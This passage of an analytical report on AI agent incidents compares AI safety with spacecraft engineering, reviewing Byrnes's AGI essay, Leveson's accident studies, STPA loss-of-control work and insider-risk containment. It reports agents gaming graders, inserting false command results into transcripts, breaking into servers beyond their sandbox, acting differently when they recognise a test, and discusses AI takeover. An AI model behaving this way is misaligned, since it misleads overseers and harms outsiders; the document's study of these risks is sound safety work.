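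Anthropic's models took their surroundings into account, which makes tests of them harder to interpret. The company rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation and ran it with several models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake. The result may therefore overstate the danger they would pose on the real internet, or it may show the same readiness to explain away evidence.

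A model could also behave better than usual because it suspects a test. Either way, developers learn less from a simulation that the model can recognise. They can reduce the problem by giving agents limits that apply in both simulated and real environments. An agent that is allowed to contact only three listed machines does not have to decide whether a fourth is part of a simulation.

### Agents that pursue a score

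EO-1's planner also had a goal, but it could only rearrange a schedule and could not investigate how its engineers judged the result. OpenAI's agents treated the grader as another target. This weakens the evidence that staged authority relies on, because a high score may show only that the agent cheated on the test.

Some agents tampered with the evidence directly by inserting false command results into at least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The insertions were all small, obvious tests, and the researchers found no successful attempt to erase earlier entries. Ground teams have long dealt with faulty sensors, but not with a spacecraft that alters its telemetry to get a better evaluation.

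OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. In some training tasks, the intended method was unavailable, and agents earned a reward by exploiting their environment instead. Such probing increased during one of the research model's training runs. Impossible tasks also mattered in the July test, where the 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22 percent of ExploitGym but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

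Anthropic also suspects that rewarding agents for cheating makes them more likely to break boundaries. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat attacked in 38 percent of runs. Developers can therefore lower the risk by removing impossible tasks and by rewarding an agent for reporting that it is stuck, two measures that spacecraft engineers have had no reason to develop.

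### Who bears the loss

Much of the harm in these tests fell on people who had no part in them, whereas the New Horizons team itself stood to lose the flyby when its spacecraft stopped working ten days before reaching Pluto. Hugging Face lost control of servers and private code. Anthropic's models read or changed the records of companies whose users did not know about the exercise, and in the January incident Claude read one person's private information. Because Anthropic had not noticed the break-in, that person heard nothing from the company until August at the earliest.

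A developer has less reason to be careful when outsiders bear part of the loss from a break-in. Suppose that pausing a test costs a developer $1 million, while continuing carries a 5 percent chance of a break-in that would cost the developer $10 million and outsiders $30 million. The expected loss from continuing is $2 million, so the developer should pause. But only $500,000 of that loss falls on the developer, so continuing is cheaper for it. Legal liability can change this by making the developer pay for the outsiders' losses too.

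A developer's liability may depend on whether it could have foreseen the harm. In its August report, OpenAI attributed the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It also called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and stressed that the flaws in the server were previously unknown.

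The same report contains the best evidence that OpenAI could have expected trouble. By the time the tests resumed on 7 July, its agents had been exchanging messages for nearly two months, had reached the internet in May and had taken over the server in June. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. If a victim sought compensation, the outcome might depend on whether a careful developer would have responded to those signals at the time.

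## The dispute over whether high-reliability engineering applies to advanced AI

Space engineers already knew how to avoid several of the mistakes behind the 2026 break-ins, so perhaps AI developers should simply adopt the safety practices of older fields. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued for adopting them on Twitter in 2021 and called rejecting them one of the dumbest mistakes smart people had ever made. In 2022 he added that the most important task was to write a specification of what a system should do, which he imagined as hundreds of pages covering specific behaviours and acceptable errors.

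Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replies that writing such a document is a waste of time. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most capable people. From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm where his colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and part of the Parker Solar Probe spacecraft. He did not work on those projects and does not claim to be an expert.

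### What high-reliability engineers need to know

In Byrnes's account, high-reliability engineers know exactly what a system should do in every situation that matters. A sensor, for example, might have to report a measurement every few milliseconds, with errors below a set limit. The engineers also know what conditions the system will face, including heat, vibration and sabotage, and they understand its parts well enough to predict that the whole will work.

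High-reliability engineers compare their predictions of a system's behaviour with simulations and laboratory tests. A test that only produces a "pass" is of limited use. They want many measurements, because a part that vibrates more than predicted can reveal a gap in their understanding even if nothing breaks. While building the system, they check the code against the specification and the specification against the system's actual purpose. The organisation has to support this work with careful staff and thorough investigations of near misses.

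The Parker team could not try out its equipment in the Sun's atmosphere before launch, but it worked there the first time.

### Why Byrnes thinks AGI is different

Byrnes's argument has five steps:

1. Much of AGI's value would come from doing things that nobody had planned. His example is an AGI that founds and runs an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon.
2. Nobody could have given Bezos a full specification in 1994, because the modern cloud computing business, for instance, did not exist yet. An AGI in his position would also take on tasks that nobody can currently imagine.
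3. AGIs would make these decisions too fast, and in too many places, for people to check them.
4. Engineers therefore cannot know what the system should do in every situation that matters.
5. They still need an equally strong reason to expect success. AGIs may one day be able to take power from people permanently, and the first time they get that chance, nobody will be able to try again.

He concludes that the engineers' practices are the bare minimum for AGI, and that nobody yet knows how to apply them. A workable specification would presumably describe the AI's motives rather than its actions. He therefore shares much of Achiam's respect for these practices but rejects Achiam's method. He also doubts that AI companies have the ability, culture or time for such work, or that most of them want to do it.

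The first two steps are convincing for an AI that runs a company and partly convincing for today's coding agents. The fourth step matters less than it seems, because some safeguards do not need a complete specification. For example, EO-1's flight software could reject a dangerous command without information about which volcano was worth photographing.

The fifth step depends on a prediction that AI will become able to take power and that people could not reverse a takeover. If that is right, people have to succeed the first time. Someone who rejects the prediction can accept more trial and error, because they would expect people to survive the failures and learn from them.

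### Objections and replies

Byrnes answers two objections in the essay. One is that a specification only has to list what the AI must not do, such as break the law. He replies that a capable AI that obeys only the letter of the rules will find loopholes, however long the list. If it obeys their spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as a 300-page specification. One commenter on the essay still considers the law a good starting point but admits that it is vague enough to need courts.

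The reply succeeds against broad prohibitions, because no software can check in general whether an action is legal. It is less successful against narrow ones, such as a ban on deleting tables, because other software can enforce them whatever the AI's motives are. That enforcement can also fail, as OpenAI's sandbox did.

The other objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can test and correct each version before moving to the next. Byrnes answers that AI will be used in conditions too different from the tests, a problem known as distribution shift. He argues that no sandbox can reproduce a world in which millions of AGIs invent technologies and coordinate with one another. He compares gradual testing to checking whether a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere by first exploding one with a tenth of its power, then one with two tenths.

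Small steps can be useful, but the comparison shows that they are not enough. Physicists could measure how the air behaved in the small explosion, compare this with their calculations, and predict what a larger one would do. High-reliability engineers want this kind of test, but it requires a good theory of what changes with size. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable.

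One reader proposes the smaller goal of making AI very reliable at narrow tasks. For example, a single response from a language model might resist certain attacks 99.99 percent of the time. The reader compares this to good engineering in cars, which helps without solving every problem. Byrnes replies that a car tested on a dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour may fail at high speed in cold rain. He considers language models better at repeating a task in familiar conditions than at coping with unfamiliar ones.

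Both points can be right because products differ. An agent that only looks up orders works in conditions much like those it was tested in, while an agent with a shell and internet access may not. Small risks also add up over many actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each independently has a 99.99 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90 percent. A reader who has worked on large cloud systems adds that beyond about 99.9 percent, each improvement is far harder to achieve than the last, partly because engineers have to give up features and make changes more slowly.

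Anton Troynikov, another commenter, would set limits on measurable quantities, such as an AI's computing power and electricity. Nobody can predict everything an AGI will do, but engineers can build a switch that cuts the power to its data centre and is not connected to any network. Such a switch is simple enough to design and test by ordinary methods. But it stops only what runs in that building, and somebody has to decide to use it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped their test in June 2026 but did not.

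Another suggestion is that if 99.9 percent of AIs behave well, engineers might build a reliable group from unreliable members. Suppose three copies of a model decide by majority vote, and each copy is wrong one time in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million. If all three are wrong about the same decisions, the majority is still wrong one time in 1,000. Copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case.

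### Five losses in spaceflight

Participants in the debate have so far assumed that high-reliability engineering works where engineers can apply it. In a 2004 study, *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found similar weaknesses behind all five of the late-1990s losses she examined.

| Mission | What went wrong | Why nobody caught it in time |
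|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 rocket | Guidance software from Ariane 4 received a speed too large for it to store, and the main and backup computers both shut down | The simulations used Ariane 4's trajectory |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Ground software used English instead of metric units, and the spacecraft flew too low into the atmosphere | The hand-calculated answers used to test the software contained the same error |
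| Mars Polar Lander | The software probably mistook the opening of the legs for touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres up | The software's requirements did not mention this false signal |
| Titan rocket with a Milstar satellite | A wrongly entered constant led to a loss of control and a useless orbit | Tests used default values instead of the constant loaded for flight |
| SOHO solar observatory | Errors in new commands and in the recovery from safe mode cut off contact for four months | The simulator lacked later changes to the onboard software |

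The Titan mission had a form of sign-off, but the quality-assurance staff checked only that the report containing the constant had all the proper signatures, not that the constant was right. Shortly before launch, an engineer noticed that the software detected no rotation, although the rocket was turning with the Earth. The engineer left a voice message for the manufacturer and emailed a supervisor, who was on holiday. The manufacturer's engineers never spoke to the person who had seen the problem.

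SOHO's safe mode had worked twice in the months before the loss. The team caused the second entry into safe mode by taking a shortcut while recovering from the first. According to the accident report, these recoveries made the operators overconfident. The safeguard's success thus helped hide the need for repairs, and managers put other work ahead of a recommended review of the software and procedures.

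People elsewhere also trusted a good record too much. JPL had navigated between planets successfully for 30 years, and many people there had come to think orbiting Mars was routine. Ariane 5's engineers kept software that had worked on Ariane 4, including a function the new rocket did not need, and that function caused the crash. Leveson argues that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another. This is slightly overstated, because earlier use can expose some faults. But the Ariane 5 crash is a clear case of the distribution shift that Byrnes fears, in a program far simpler than an AI.

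Ariane's backup computer did not help because it ran the same software and received the same number. Leveson also cites experiments in which programs written by separate groups for the same task tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. These results count against any plan that relies on many similar AIs to correct one another.

In several of the five cases, nobody was responsible for the whole process. Investigators could not find a single person in charge of producing Titan's constants. The programme office had halved its support for monitoring software development since 1994, partly because it considered the software mature. The job of NASA's director for SOHO operations had once been full-time, but by the time of the loss it took up less than a tenth of one person's hours.

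These cases cannot show how much each weakness raised the risk, because Leveson chose missions that had failed, and successful missions may also have had overworked staff and poor communication. She relied largely on official reports, some of which barely examined how the software was written. The study does show that space agencies with formal reviews, simulators and safe modes can still lose spacecraft when those safeguards are mostly not put into practice.

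### Safety as control across an organisation

In most of these accidents, the software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was wrong. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* therefore treats machines, operators and managers as parts of one system. Each level has to keep the one below it within safe limits, and needs accurate information about that level to do so. An accident can happen even when no part breaks, if a limit is missing or a warning goes to the wrong person.

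Her method for finding such gaps is STPA. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, look for control actions that would be dangerous, and work out what could cause them. One of Byrnes's readers recommends STPA because it starts with unwanted outcomes and doesn't require describing everything the system should do.

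*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to coding agents inside a fictional AI company based on public documents. It defines "loss of control" as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

They found about 50 gaps. For example, the documents name someone with authority to expand a model's use, but nobody with authority to reduce it. The documents also mention a power to pause or restrict models without identifying who holds it. Perseverance's team, by contrast, wrote down in advance what would make it return to the old planning method. Monitoring can also be too slow. If an alert takes 30 minutes and an agent acts every five seconds, the agent can take 360 more actions before anyone learns of the problem.

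Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may have filled these gaps without saying so, and that other analysts might draw the map differently. So their results are best read as questions to ask a company.

This work weakens one part of Byrnes's case, because analysts don't need to predict an AGI's business decisions to notice that no one is responsible for stopping it. But it does not solve his main problem, understanding the AI well enough to trust it where control might fail. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their framework does not address alignment, the problem of giving an AI the aims its developers intend. The framework covers a simple system with one controller, but not yet groups of agents or AI that improves itself. They call its use for AGI an open question.

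### AI agents as fallible workers

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents with human workers instead. It points out that hospitals, airlines and other safety-critical organisations have long depended on people who act independently and creatively. Safety experts assume that these people will make mistakes. They can correct the individual, for example through training or discipline, or change the surrounding system so that a mistake does less harm. The paper argues that AI developers have concentrated on correcting the agent and should pay more attention to the system around it.

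One paper takes a standard list of twelve causes of human error and looks for an equivalent of each in AI agents. An agent can receive more text than it can handle and lose track of a safety instruction, which the paper compares to fatigue. An agent can also favour speed over accuracy, much as a worker under pressure does. The paper suggests giving each agent a defined role, passing data-heavy subtasks to other agents, and restricting the language each agent uses so that other software can check its output.

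This comparison explains how an organisation can safely delegate work it has not specified, which the spacecraft comparison cannot. An airline defines the pilot's role, trains the crew and designs the cockpit so that one slip rarely causes a crash, without writing down every decision the pilot will make. Bezos had no specification either, but laws, contracts and a board of directors constrained him.

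The comparison fails where agents behave unlike people. Bellay and colleagues note that a small change in wording can produce a very different action, so an agent's good behaviour in one case is weaker evidence about the next. An agent may also reject a forbidden action, then rephrase it until it no longer recognises it as forbidden. People rationalise too, but a thousand copies of one agent may all do so in the same way. The paper is also a short research proposal with no experiments, and some of its parallels are little more than shared names. Fatigue in a worker, for example, requires rest, but an agent with too much text can start again with less.

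### AI models as insider risks

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks and assume from the start that a model is compromised. In security, an insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, who can do damage by mistake, through malice, or because an attacker has taken over their account.

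Companies already give employees separate identities, limit their access and record what they do. Nadella would extend this to models, with the controls outside the model so that it cannot change them. He also proposes that no model should be the only check on its own work, that every significant action should leave a record the model cannot alter, and that an authorised person should be able to stop the model mid-task. He repeated the proposal in Sydney in November. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, adds that a bank does not let a brilliant analyst sign for its treasury account, because the analyst's ability does not give them that authority.

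Insider security addresses deliberate action by something with valid access, a danger that spacecraft fault protection mostly leaves out. A security team that expected such action would have had more reason to isolate the server that OpenAI's agents shared and to prevent the agents from accessing the records of their work.

But many controls on insiders work partly because people fear being caught. An employee who steals data can lose a job or go to prison, and an agent has no comparable stake. Investigators can also question a few suspects, while a company may run thousands of agents whose records no one has time to read. Nadella recognises part of this problem when he warns that using models to watch other models can leave a company with one system it does not understand inside another.

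His emergency brake also doesn't solve the problem of the half-finished payment, and limiting an agent's access helps only if the agent can still do its job. Microsoft sells both AI agents and security software, so it has a commercial interest in companies believing they can use models safely without trusting them.

Nadella explicitly sets alignment aside and starts with containment, which is reasonable for a model that people can still contain. Byrnes's fifth step concerns AI that could defeat its containment, and the lack of an account of the AI's motives would matter most for such a system.
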